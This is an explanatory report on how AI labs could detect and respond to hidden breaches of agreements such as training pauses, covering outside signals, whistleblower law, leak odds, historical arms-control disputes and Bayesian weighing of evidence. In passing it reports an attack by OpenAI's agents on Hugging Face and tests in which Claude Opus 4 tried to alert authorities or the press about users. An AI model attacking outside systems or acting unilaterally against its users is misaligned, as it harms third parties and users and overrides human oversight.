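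When a lab doesn't release an expected model, outsiders may not know whether the model even exists. In 2024 Anthropic removed a reference to its planned Claude 3.5 Opus from its website. In a Bloomberg report quoted by Willison (2024), a spokesperson called this a marketing decision to show only available models. There was a plausible innocent explanation for the missing release. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* recounts press reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were all disappointed with recent large training runs. But the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Anthropic had finished the model, found that it performed well and used it to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In January 2025 Amodei denied that a larger model had played any part in training Sonnet. Outsiders could not prove either account from the products on sale.

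A sudden jump in benchmark scores is at least evidence that something has changed. When Anthropic published scores for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, *Over eight months of progress in two* concluded that the company seemed to have made half a year's normal progress in two months, and asked whether this was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. The loss curves that the two labs published in November and December support the idea of a faster trend in pretraining. However, according to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's capability scores had not sped up nearly as much as its loss. So an outsider who noticed the jump at once still had to wait more than half a year for data that could help explain it, and got that data only because the labs chose to publish it.

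### A ranking by speed and reliability

No study has measured how well any of these signals reveals hidden AI training, so this ranking is a judgement. The most useful signal comes first, assuming the lab is large, American and trying to hide a breach. "Reliability" means how much a clear signal should raise a rival's suspicion.

| Rank | Signal | Speed | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benchmark jump that outsiders have measured | Slow | Moderate |
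| 2 | Statements to investors | Slow | Moderate for total capacity, low for a single run |
| 3 | Staff moves | Medium | Low to moderate if many specialists move together |
| 4 | Product releases, judged by timing alone | Slow | Low |
| 5 | Job advertisements | Fast | Low |
| 6 | Usage limits | Fast | Low |
| 7 | Prices | Slow | Very low |
| 8 | Papers that stop | Very slow | Very low for a lab that already publishes little |

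Benchmark jumps rank first because a lab can't easily explain away a public model far stronger than the agreement should have allowed. They can't reveal a model the lab never releases. If a lab regularly publishes its methods, a halt in publication would move up to about third. The fast signals rank near the bottom because demand, staff turnover and competition produce them all the time. A rival could still use them to decide what to ask an evaluator to check.

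## Learning from leaks and employee disclosures

When Lab B tightens its usage limits, the engineer who reassigned the chips knows why, while outsiders can only guess. If Lab B is training a forbidden model under a false label, some of its staff wrote the training code, someone chose the label, and someone may have asked in a message whether this was allowed.

That message would be valuable evidence, because job records alone can't show whether a breach was deliberate. Insiders can also reveal that a project was left out of the logs or that nobody ran a safety test. Insiders can help an honest lab too. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists whistleblower protections among four ways to verify developers' claims, since employees who can speak safely can also credibly confirm true claims.

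### From one engineer to a rival lab

Suppose Lab B has promised to pause all training. In the third week, an engineer there notices that a job labelled as serving customers is changing a model's parameters, which serving customers never does. Lab A will hear of this only if several other conditions are met.

A leak requires someone who knows enough to report the breach, and Baker and colleagues list the likely witnesses to each kind. A forbidden run on declared chips involves the researchers who work on it, the managers who order it, the people who run the cluster and anyone who falsifies records. A secret data centre also involves builders, guards, chip and electricity suppliers, and finance and legal staff. As a rough guide to how many people work on an ordinary model, published author lists include 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini,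 though a secret project would presumably use fewer.

Many witnesses to a breach would not recognise it as one. An engineer may remember that a cluster was busy in May without knowing that Lab B declared it idle. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest letting employees privately read the lab's declarations about their own work, on a computer whose screen neither the lab nor the inspector can see, and then say whether anything is wrong.

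The engineer also needs evidence that others can check. A job number, a date and the name of the cluster may be enough, because an auditor can look up the rest. Copying code or the model would be riskier for the engineer and would expose Lab B's secrets. US trade secret law gives immunity to people who confidentially pass secrets to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but breaking an agreement between labs may not be illegal. Baker and colleagues want the parties to agree beforehand that staff may describe a breach and say where to look, but may not hand over models, data or code.

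A lab, or a government behind it, might watch employees closely enough to notice who contacts an inspector. Baker and colleagues propose sending all the relevant employees to the inspector's office at regular intervals, for visits of equal length, so that anyone with something to report does not stand out.

Someone then has to check the report, and how long that takes depends on their access to the job records. An embedded evaluator who can already read them might confirm the engineer's story in a day. A state prosecutor would first have to obtain the records and find someone who understands them. Even a confirmed report helps Lab A only if someone shares it with Lab A.

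### Protection in California, Europe and Washington

SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, also protects some whistleblowers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee may report a violation of the law to the authorities. Violations include breaking the company's own published framework and making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents may also report a "specific and substantial danger" when nobody has broken a law, but only if the danger comes from a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.

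Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and brief the board every quarter. The law also bans contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures, according to the text on FindLaw. If an employee sues over retaliation, the burden of proof can shift to the company.

SB 53's whistleblower protections have large gaps. The law does not protect outside evaluators or contractors, and a California State Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill. It does not explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press. It also does not protect whistleblowers' relatives, which LawAI considers a strong deterrent to whistleblowing in the Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for each act of retaliation, though the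 employee can also sue for damages.

SB 53 also applies only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. In January 2026, LawAI counted two publicly known developers that had done so, OpenAI and xAI. A lab that had always stayed under a limit of 10^26 FLOP would fall outside the law, and its employees would have only California's general protection for reporting illegal acts.

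The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects more people. It covers contractors, volunteers, shareholders and former staff as well as employees, and extends to colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. It also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time, normally within three months, or if the danger is imminent. In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened an encrypted reporting channel that lets it exchange messages with anonymous sources. An engineer in San Francisco can also write to the AI Office, but would struggle to use European employment law against an American employer.

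The United States has no equivalent federal law. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* has been before Congress since May 2025. It would protect reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health, public safety or national security, without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and then sue for reinstatement and double back pay, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

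In June 2026 two senators proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time covering contractors too. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, considered this the best chance of a vote. None of the proposals had become law when they wrote in August. Another bipartisan draft bill would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), so a federal law could also weaken California's existing protections.

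### Whether a broken promise between labs would count

An employee who reports a breach of a promise between labs is not automatically protected, because the promise is not a law. Under SB 53, protection depends largely on what Lab B has published.

If Lab B wrote the pause into its safety framework, training during the pause would break the framework, and any employee could report it. Lab B could delete the promise first, but it would have to publish a justification for a material change, which Lab A would see. If Lab B left the pause out of its framework but kept telling the public that it was pausing, its public claim might be a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, though lawyers could argue over whether the pause was risk management or an ordinary business decision. If Lab B made the promise only privately, an employee would probably have to show a danger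 that met the 50-casualty threshold. A month of forbidden training might be very important to Lab A and still fall far below that threshold.

The White House accord has the same weakness. Its signatories promised to have outside auditors, but an employee who knew that an auditor was seeing doctored files would need some other legal basis for reporting it. The AI Act doesn't require labs to keep promises to each other either. Labs that wanted their staff to be able to report a breach could fix much of this by copying the agreement into their published frameworks on the day they signed it.

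If a listed company misled investors about its compliance, an employee could also report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in larger cases.

Even a protected report goes to an official. The table assumes that Lab B had put the pause in its framework.

| Who hears first | Is the engineer protected? | Who can check | When Lab A learns of it |
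|---|---|---|---|
| Lab B's internal channel | Yes, though Lab B may work out who it was | Lab B | If Lab B chooses to tell |
| California's Attorney General | Yes | State investigators | If the state acts publicly; there is no deadline |
| The EU's AI Office | Yes in Europe, doubtful in California | The European Commission | If the Commission acts publicly |
| An embedded evaluator | Not under SB 53 | The evaluator, from Lab B's records | When the evaluator's terms allow |
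| A journalist | Not explicitly under SB 53 | Other sources | On publication |
| Lab A | Not under SB 53 | Nobody without access to Lab B | At once, but without proof |

Lab A is therefore least certain to learn of a breach through the channels with the best legal protection. An agreement could fix this by making the evaluator an official recipient of reports, forbidding retaliation against anyone who reports to it, and requiring the evaluator to tell the other labs within a fixed number of days whether it had confirmed a breach.

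### OpenAI's exit agreements and what has changed since

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, even though refusing put at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that the law had offered him little protection. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

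SB 53 has since made some of those risks reportable and banned contracts that block protected reports. But a contract can discourage people from reporting even when no court would enforce it. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It found that broad confidentiality agreements discourage reporting because employees don't know the terms are unenforceable. The SEC treats merely imposing such an agreement as a violation, and Sayidali and colleagues want the same rule for AI. They also want Congress to state that taking back an employee's shares is illegal retaliation, which the current bills leave unclear.

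A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 concerned the kind of contact that an agreement between labs would need. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company fired the three for what it called a breach of trust. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Another, Mikita Balesni, had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. OpenAI said that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

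Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, points out that the firings came two days after OpenAI signed the accord, which promises outside auditors. Koch runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, so this is an advocate's reading. Outsiders can't establish what the three fired employees did. But an OpenAI employee deciding whether to mention something awkward to an evaluator now knows of a colleague who says he lost his job over that kind of conversation.

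### How often secrets come out

In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes published a formula for how long a conspiracy can stay secret. In its simplest form it is

exposure = 1 − e^(−pNt)

where N is the number of people who know, t is the time in years, and p is the chance that any one of them exposes the secret in a given year. To estimate p, Grimes used three secrets that had come out: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated, and unsound forensic work at the FBI. He adopted the lowest result, about 4.09 × 10^−6, or four in a million.

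If 500 people at Lab B know about a forbidden training run, the formula gives a 0.2% chance of exposure in a year (4.09 × 10^−6 × 500 × 1 = 0.002). The chance would reach 50% only after about 340 years, so on this estimate Lab A should not rely on insiders to reveal the run.

The estimate of p is much too weak to support that conclusion. Grimes's low value comes from the surveillance case, where he counted all of the agency's roughly 30,000 employees as knowing the secret. Far fewer probably did, which would make the true rate higher. The FBI case involved about 500 people over the same six years and gives a rate 60 times as high. The estimate is also biased upward, because all three secrets came out and those that never did can't be counted. The formula also assumes that each person's willingness to talk is fixed and independent of everyone else's, but one resignation can encourage several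 others, and a firing can silence a whole team.

The table applies the formula to one year of secrecy. The last column uses an invented rate for staff who have a safe channel and a reason to use it.

| People who know | Grimes's estimate | Rate from the FBI case | 1 in 100 per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 22% | Almost 100% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 12% | 99% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 1.2% | 39% |
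| 5 | 0.002% | 0.1% | 5% |

AI labs in 2026 seem to leak more than Grimes's estimate implies. More than two dozen sources spoke to Axios for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). If they were all employees, and the two companies had 20,000 staff between them, about one in 800 talked for a single article, some 300 times Grimes's yearly rate. However, they were sharing a worry that was common among their colleagues. Revealing a specific breach that only twelve people know about takes more nerve, because the company can question all twelve.

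Some embarrassing facts also stayed secret for a while. Koch writes that OpenAI concealed at least one attack by its agents for weeks, until external investigators found it. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. A secret training run, by contrast, has no victim outside the lab who could report it.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons, which provided for no inspections, and then greatly expanded its own programme. Biopreparat, an organisation that was presented as a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines, ran much of the programme, which employed tens of thousands of people at its peak.

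Western governments had grounds to suspect that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent American scientists found that plausible. The West learned the scale of the programme only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France.

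With 30,000 people over 16 years, Grimes's low estimate gives an 86% chance of exposure, and the chance passes 50% in less than six years. The Soviet secret lasted longer than the formula suggests, though one case can't refute it. For a safety agreement, how soon a breach is exposed matters more than whether it is eventually exposed. The prospect of a defector revealing the breach 16 years later would not deter a lab from breaking a promise to pause for six months.

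The British and American governments preferred quiet diplomacy, so they did not publish what Pasechnik told them. They confronted Moscow privately in 1990, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. The public therefore learned nothing from Pasechnik's disclosures for some time, even though he was a senior insider with detailed knowledge.

Leaks are in some ways more likely from AI labs in California than the Soviet case suggests. Soviet scientists needed permission to travel, had no free press to call and risked prison or worse, whereas an American engineer can quit and join a rival within days. But a government hiding an AI project could impose conditions much closer to the Soviet ones.

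### Rewarding the first to confess

Price-fixing cartels also depend on their members' silence, and competition authorities use leniency programmes to break it. The first member to confess and cooperate escapes punishment, while the others face full penalties. Each member then has to worry that another will confess first.

The United States started such a programme in 1978, but prosecutors kept a lot of discretion over whether to grant immunity, and the programme attracted about one application a year. In 1993 the Justice Department made immunity automatic for the first company to come forward before an investigation began, extended it to that company's cooperating employees, and made it possible even after an investigation had started. Applications rose to more than one a month.

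More confessions could simply mean there were more cartels. The economist Nathan Miller addressed this problem in 2009 by looking at how the number of cartels discovered changed over time. If leniency works, discoveries should jump as existing cartels collapse, then fall below the old level because fewer companies form new ones. American discoveries followed that pattern. Miller estimated that the 1993 leniency reform raised the detection rate by about 60% and cut cartel formation by about as much. The estimate depends on a model because nobody can observe undetected cartels.

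Offering immunity to the first cartel member that confesses relies on every member being guilty and able to report the others. The same rule would fit AI labs only if several of them cheated together and kept quiet about each other. If one lab alone breaks a pause, the other labs are its victims and have nothing to confess. The accomplices are that lab's own managers and engineers, and perhaps the cloud company that rents it the chips. Immunity should therefore go to the first person or supplier who reports the breach with evidence that an evaluator can confirm.

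A reward could make up for the shares an employee might lose. Wasil and colleagues cite a 2016 case in which three whistleblowers exposed the misuse of customers' money at the investment bank Merrill Lynch. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the whistleblowers received 20% of that, or $83 million. If each lab deposited $1 billion that it would forfeit for a proven breach, even 5% of one deposit would give the first witness $50 million, 25 times what Kokotajlo stood to lose. Rewards that large would tempt people to invent breaches, so Baker and colleagues would pay only for independently confirmed allegations.

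A lab that finds a breach by its own staff should also have a reason to report it. If an honest mistake carries the same penalty as a hidden one, the lab's managers may be tempted to say nothing. The agreement could waive most of the penalty for a lab that reports first, as long as it also secures the forbidden model so that no one can use it. Otherwise a lab could train the model, report it in time and keep the benefit.

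### Fewer people who know

A lab planning a breach would try to keep the number of witnesses small. It could tell most of the project's staff that their work was permitted, which is what many employees of Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons organization, believed about theirs. Engineers who tune the network between chips don't need to know what the chips are training. Letting staff check the lab's declarations would make the deception harder, because the lab would need a false story that fit what each of them had seen.

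Owning shares gives the remaining witnesses a financial reason to stay quiet. Their shares may become much more valuable if a hidden run succeeds, and exposing it would reduce the value of their own savings. Most employees of private labs can sell shares only when the company arranges a sale, so the company can also make them wait to sell.

Loyalty may be a harder obstacle to disclosure than money. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, said he had believed the Americans were secretly running their own biological weapons programme. A manager at Lab B could similarly tell the team that Lab A is surely cheating. Good evidence that Lab A is keeping the agreement would weaken that excuse if Lab B's engineers saw it.

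The biggest change is that AI systems now do much of the work once done by people who could report a breach. A few years ago, hundreds of people contributed to a frontier model. If agents write the code, start the jobs and fix the failures, a forbidden run might need only a few executives and someone who controls access to the cluster. In the table above, even for the staff most likely to talk, going from 500 people to five lowers the chance of exposure within a year from 99% to 5%.

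Automation helps less with hiding a secret data centre, which still needs builders, electricians and guards. Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of requiring labs to train the AI systems they use as engineers to refuse to help with a breach and to report it. This is plausible, since in tests that Anthropic described in 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to alert the authorities or the press to wrongdoing by users that had been made up for the tests. But such a model could raise false alarms, and the lab could train the behaviour out again, although whoever ordered that change would be another person who could disclose the breach.

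## Weighing ambiguous evidence and disputed accusations

Lab A is less likely to get a confession than a mix of weaker evidence, such as a power reading it can't explain, a rumour, and a finding that Lab B disputes. It has to judge from this evidence how likely it is that Lab B has cheated, and decide what to do before it is sure.

### What one alarm is worth

Suppose a monitoring system raises an alarm in 80% of breaches, but also in 10% of cases where the lab is honest. If Lab A thought there was a 5% chance that Lab B was cheating before the alarm, it should put the chance at about 30% afterwards, not 80%.

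To see why, imagine 1,000 labs in Lab B's position. Fifty are cheating, and 40 of those set off the alarm. The other 950 are honest, and 95 of those set it off too. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30%, come from cheating labs.

The calculation is quicker with odds. A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19. The alarm is eight times as likely to go off if Lab B is cheating as if it isn't (80% versus 10%). Multiplying the odds by this likelihood ratio gives 8 to 19, or a chance of 8/27 ≈ 30%. A second independent alarm of the same quality makes the odds 64 to 19, or about 77%, and a third raises the chance to about 96%. If the first alarm had not gone off, the chance of cheating would have dropped from 5% to about 1%.

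All this depends on the alarms being independent, meaning that a false alarm from one does not make a false alarm from the other more likely. If the second alarm is a newspaper's account of the same meter reading, its multiplier is 1 and the chance stays at 30%. Many real alarms are partly independent. For example, a heatwave that raises the reading on one meter will probably raise it on the next. If the second alarm goes off in 60% of the honest cases where the first already has, instead of 10%, its multiplier is 80/60 ≈ 1.3, and the chance rises to 36%.

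### A power rise, a late release and an anonymous tip

Lab A and Lab B have both promised to pause training. In the second month, power use at one of Lab B's sites rises by 15%, Lab B postpones a product, and a journalist receives an anonymous message about a secret training run. The percentages below are invented.

| Sign | Chance if Lab B is cheating | Chance if Lab B is honest | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
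| Unexplained power rise | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Delayed release | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |
| Anonymous tip | 20% | 2% | 10 |

Multiplying the likelihood ratios for the three signs raises the odds of cheating 40-fold, from 1:19 to 40:19, or a 68% chance. But if a newspaper had reported the power rise a week before the tip, anyone could have read the story and guessed the rest. If such a tip would then arrive in 8% of honest cases, its ratio falls from 10 to 2.5, and the chance of cheating falls to 34%.

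The rival's initial estimate of the chance of a breach matters just as much. With the full 40-fold multiplier, a trusting rival who began at 1% ends at 29%, while a suspicious one who began at 20% ends at 91%. Two reasonable people could therefore read the same evidence and disagree about whether to retaliate, so the labs have good reason to agree beforehand on what each kind of evidence would justify.

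| Sign | Innocent explanations | Best next check |
|---|---|---|
| Power rise | Hot weather, more customers, tests of new servers | Measure the power in detail for a day and look for the rhythm of training |
| Delayed release | Failed safety tests, a bug, a disappointing model | Have an evaluator read the dated test results |
| Anonymous tip | A misunderstanding, a grudge, a retold news story, a rival's invention | Ask for a job number and date, then look up the job |

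The best check is the one whose result depends most on whether Lab B is guilty. Asking Lab B why the product is late would be nearly useless, because an honest lab and a cheating one would both mention safety tests. A day of power measurements would be much more informative. Suppose the measurements catch 87% of hidden runs, as in the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, and give false alarms only 1% of the time. Lab A's estimate of the probability that Lab B is guilty would then rise from 34% to 98% if they detected a hidden run, and fall to about 6% if they didn't. The real detection and false alarm rates may be worse.

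### Punishing partners who did not cheat

Some alarms will remain unexplained even after good checks. A lab that can count on the benefit of the doubt in these cases can cheat safely, though giving it to an honest partner seems only fair.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies this problem in a model of a cartel whose members agree to produce less to keep prices high. Each company can see the market price but not how much the others produce. The price falls if a member overproduces, but also if customers buy less. So the companies agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all go back to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the agreement.

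If the companies choose the trigger and the length of the price war well, none of them ever cheats, and they all know it. When the price falls, they therefore know that weak demand is the cause. They start the price war anyway, because otherwise any company could overproduce next time and blame weak demand, and keeping the agreement would no longer pay. For each company, the extra profit from producing slightly more has to be balanced by the added risk of a price war, multiplied by what the company would lose in it.

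Green and Porter think the American railway freight cartel of the 1880s may have worked this way. The estimates they cite imply roughly one price war a year, each lasting about ten weeks.

The payoffs from the pause example at the start can show what this means for labs. Each lab gets 3 points a month while both pause, 1 while both train, and 4 if it trains alone. After an alarm, both labs suspend the pause for L months. The alarm goes off with probability q in an honest month and s in a month when one lab cheats. If the labs care equally about all future months, the threat deters cheating when

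(s − q) × 2L / (1 + qL) ≥ 1

The 1 on the right is what a lab gains from a month of cheating. On the left, s − q is how much cheating raises the risk of a suspension. A suspended lab loses 2 points a month for L months, and dividing by 1 + qL accounts for the false alarms that would have interrupted some of those months even if the lab hadn't cheated.

| Alarm in an honest month | Alarm in a month of cheating | Shortest suspension that deters | Time honest labs spend suspended |
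|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1 month | 9% |
| 10% | 30% | 4 months | 29% |
| 10% | 20% | 10 months | 50% |
| 10% | 15% | None is long enough | |
| 1% | 40% | 2 months | 2% |

With a poor enough alarm, no threat of this kind works. The alarm in the bottom row misses more than half of all cheating months, but it goes off by mistake so rarely that honest labs lose much less time than with the more sensitive alarm in the top row. *green porter model and aps1986* (2010) quotes the economist David Pearce making the general point in 1992 that punishing mildly on a wide range of signals is usually less efficient, because it separates good behaviour from bad less well. Labs should therefore use weak signals to start an inspection, and retaliate firmly only on strong ones.

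The suspension should also have a fixed end. If every alarm led to permanent retaliation, a 10% monthly false alarm rate would end an agreement between honest labs after ten months on average, and sooner with more labs to watch. A slightly looser limit may also help. Green and Porter mention Porter's result that cartels do best by restricting output a little less than a monopolist would, since this reduces the need for price wars.

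Several of the model's assumptions fit labs badly. Its companies can't single out a suspect, so all of them are punished, whereas a power meter or job log belongs to a particular lab. The punishment in the model is a price war, which benefits customers, but suspending a pause allows the training it was meant to prevent. It would be better to start with penalties that don't restart the race, such as forfeiting a deposit or temporarily giving up some compute. The model's companies also all see the same price, while labs may see different evidence. If only Lab A hears a tip and resumes training in response, Lab B will think Lab A has broken the agreement.

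### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, publicly accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons to its allies for use in Laos and Cambodia. Refugees had described a deadly yellow rain from aircraft and handed in leaves with yellow spots. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota reported finding the poisons in some of the samples. *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) reports that the United States had protested privately to Laos, Vietnam and the Soviet Union in 1979, and that all three had rejected the charge.

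*The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) describes how the evidence was discredited. In January 1982 a British government scientist examined a sample under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. Two years later, in Thailand, Meselson and two bee researchers watched wild honeybees, flying almost too high to see, cover an acre or more with droppings that left the same kind of yellow spots.

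The laboratory results did not hold up either. A US Army laboratory tested 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks and found no fungal poisons in any of them, and British, Swedish and French government laboratories found none in theirs. The Minnesota laboratory had previously worked with large amounts of the same poisons, which could have contaminated its tests. An internal US report from 1987 listed positive results for 24 of 146 people (16%) who were supposed to be unexposed. The Minnesota laboratory had reported positives in nearly 40% of samples from alleged victims. Even if all the alleged victims had been poisoned, a positive result would have multiplied the odds of poisoning by only about 2.4.

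The early interviews were no more reliable. Interpreters had picked only refugees who said they had witnessed attacks, and the questions assumed that the attacks had happened. When a joint team from the State and Defense Departments re-interviewed a man who had reported seeing attacks "with his own eyes", he said that others had told him about them. In 1985 the team told Washington that the evidence from Laos was too incomplete or implausible to support conclusions. The government has never publicly acknowledged this finding or withdrawn the charge.

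Katz and Singer (2007), in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, disagree with Meselson and Robinson. They find that declassified evidence "strongly supports" the use of chemical or biological weapons, though they do not make a definitive judgement. But if the hundreds of alleged attacks took place, it is hard to explain why nobody recovered a chemical munition. Suspicion was reasonable because the Soviet Union did have a biological weapons programme, but that did not strengthen the evidence from the Laos samples.

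### The Krasnoyarsk radar

A 1972 treaty limiting missile defences allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build new early-warning radars only at the edge of their territory, facing outwards. In 1983, the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) reported, an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction deep inside Siberia. The Soviet government replied that the radar would track objects in space, a purpose for which the treaty allowed radars anywhere.

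In a January 1984 report to Congress (Reagan Library, 1984), President Reagan said the radar was "almost certainly" a violation but presented the yellow rain charge as a fact. He was more confident about the accusation that was later discredited than about the one that turned out to be true.

Soviet officials knew that the Americans were right about the radar. Hoffman (2010) published a December 1986 memo in *The Glasnost tours* in which a Communist Party arms expert admitted the violation to his superiors. In September 1987 the Soviets let members of the US Congress visit the site, and the group took more than 1,000 photographs. Reagan (1987) wrote in *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives and the President* that the visit did not change the American assessment, which rested on where the radar stood and which way it faced. The Soviets then promised to halt construction for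 a year, but Reagan noted that the remaining work was indoors, so outsiders could hardly tell whether it had stopped.

By then both governments had a lot of pride at stake. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*, an ambassador said the radar had become a matter of "face". American officials looked for a way to let the Soviets back down. The State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* suggested that the Soviets could dismantle the radar and salvage part of their investment for other uses. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly admitted the violation in October 1989, six years after the satellite photographs, and dismantling began the following spring.

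The accusers were right about the breach, but many misjudged the motive. American hardliners took the radar as evidence that Moscow was preparing to fight a nuclear war. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), the Soviet military chose the site mainly because building at a permitted one in the far north would have been much harder and more expensive.

### Iraq's alleged weapons

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and had resumed making chemical weapons. The United States and its allies invaded five months later and found none of this. The WMD Commission, which the president appointed to investigate the failure, concluded in its March 2005 *Case Study* that these assessments "were all wrong".

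Nearly all the information on Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The commission warned that daily reports on a topic can look like independent confirmation even when they all come from the same source.

The analysts were also strongly suspicious from the start, understandably, because they had discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than they had thought. After that, they came to demand proof that Iraq had no weapons, and some treated evidence that it had none as a sign of concealment. When Iraq said that some aluminium tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story, although the tubes matched those used in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

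Inspections can't change anyone's mind if finding weapons and failing to find them both count as evidence of guilt. According to *Bush Threw Us a 'Curveball'*, an opinion article in The Nation, UN inspectors had extraordinary access to Iraq before the invasion and were not finding the weapons. Suppose an analyst was 90% sure that Iraq had a weapons programme and thought a search would find a real one 70% of the time. The analyst should have been 73% sure after one fruitless search and 45% sure after a second, independent one.

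Some officials had serious doubts about Curveball before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the United Nations, but nobody told Powell. Even after the invasion, the CIA was reluctant to admit that Curveball was a fabricator because it worried about how the admission would look to senior officials, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, so a monitoring body could presumably make the same mistakes without any such pressure.

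| Dispute | Who judged | Main evidence | Time to a reliable answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow rain | The accusing government, then outside scientists | Refugees' accounts and one laboratory | About two and a half years after the public charge | Charge discredited but not withdrawn |
| Krasnoyarsk | The two governments | Satellite photographs | Six years to an admission | Radar dismantled |
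| Iraq | The accusing governments, then investigators after the invasion | A fabricator, ambiguous purchases and past behaviour | About two and a half years | War, then an official finding of error |

In all three cases, the accuser publicly committed itself before any neutral body had settled the question. Krasnoyarsk was the easiest case to judge because the treaty specified something a photograph could show.

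### Ways to handle a dispute between labs

The 1972 arms agreements came with a joint Soviet-American commission that met in private. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* reports that, before Reagan took office, the Soviets had either adequately explained or stopped every practice that the Americans challenged there. The commission could not settle the dispute over the radar at Krasnoyarsk, where the Soviets stood to lose an expensive building and were not telling the truth.

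| Procedure | Who judges | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private query | The lab that asks | Fast and cheap, and nobody loses face | Warns a cheating lab, which may destroy records |
| Joint commission | Both labs | Clears up technical misunderstandings | Deadlock if the accused lab lies |
| Challenge inspection | An evaluator | Produces new evidence from inside | Exposes secrets, and a rival can use it to harass |
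| Neutral panel | Outsiders whom both labs accepted beforehand | Others can trust the verdict | Slow without a deadline |
| Public charge | The public, customers and governments | Warns everyone and puts pressure on the accused | Hard to withdraw, and makes it harder to back down |

Labs could take these steps in order, with a deadline for each. Before Lab A sends its query, the evaluator should secure Lab B's job records so that Lab B can't alter them once warned. If Lab B's answer didn't resolve the matter within a few days, the evaluator would inspect, and the panel would then decide whether a breach occurred. A public charge would come last, or sooner if Lab B refused the inspection. The deadlines must be shorter if a cheating lab would gain quickly from its breach.

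Refusing an inspection should count against Lab B, but only moderately, because an honest lab may refuse in order to protect its secrets. If 90% of cheating labs would refuse and 30% of honest ones would, a refusal triples the odds that Lab B is cheating. Lab B can lower the 30% figure by agreeing in advance to an inspector it trusts.

The labs should also decide how much error they will tolerate. The United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but nobody could predict a test's size exactly, so they agreed not to treat one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as violations. A compute cap could have a similar allowance for miscounted runs. Lab B might learn to use the whole allowance every year, so the evaluator should still record each case.

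### Accusations made for gain

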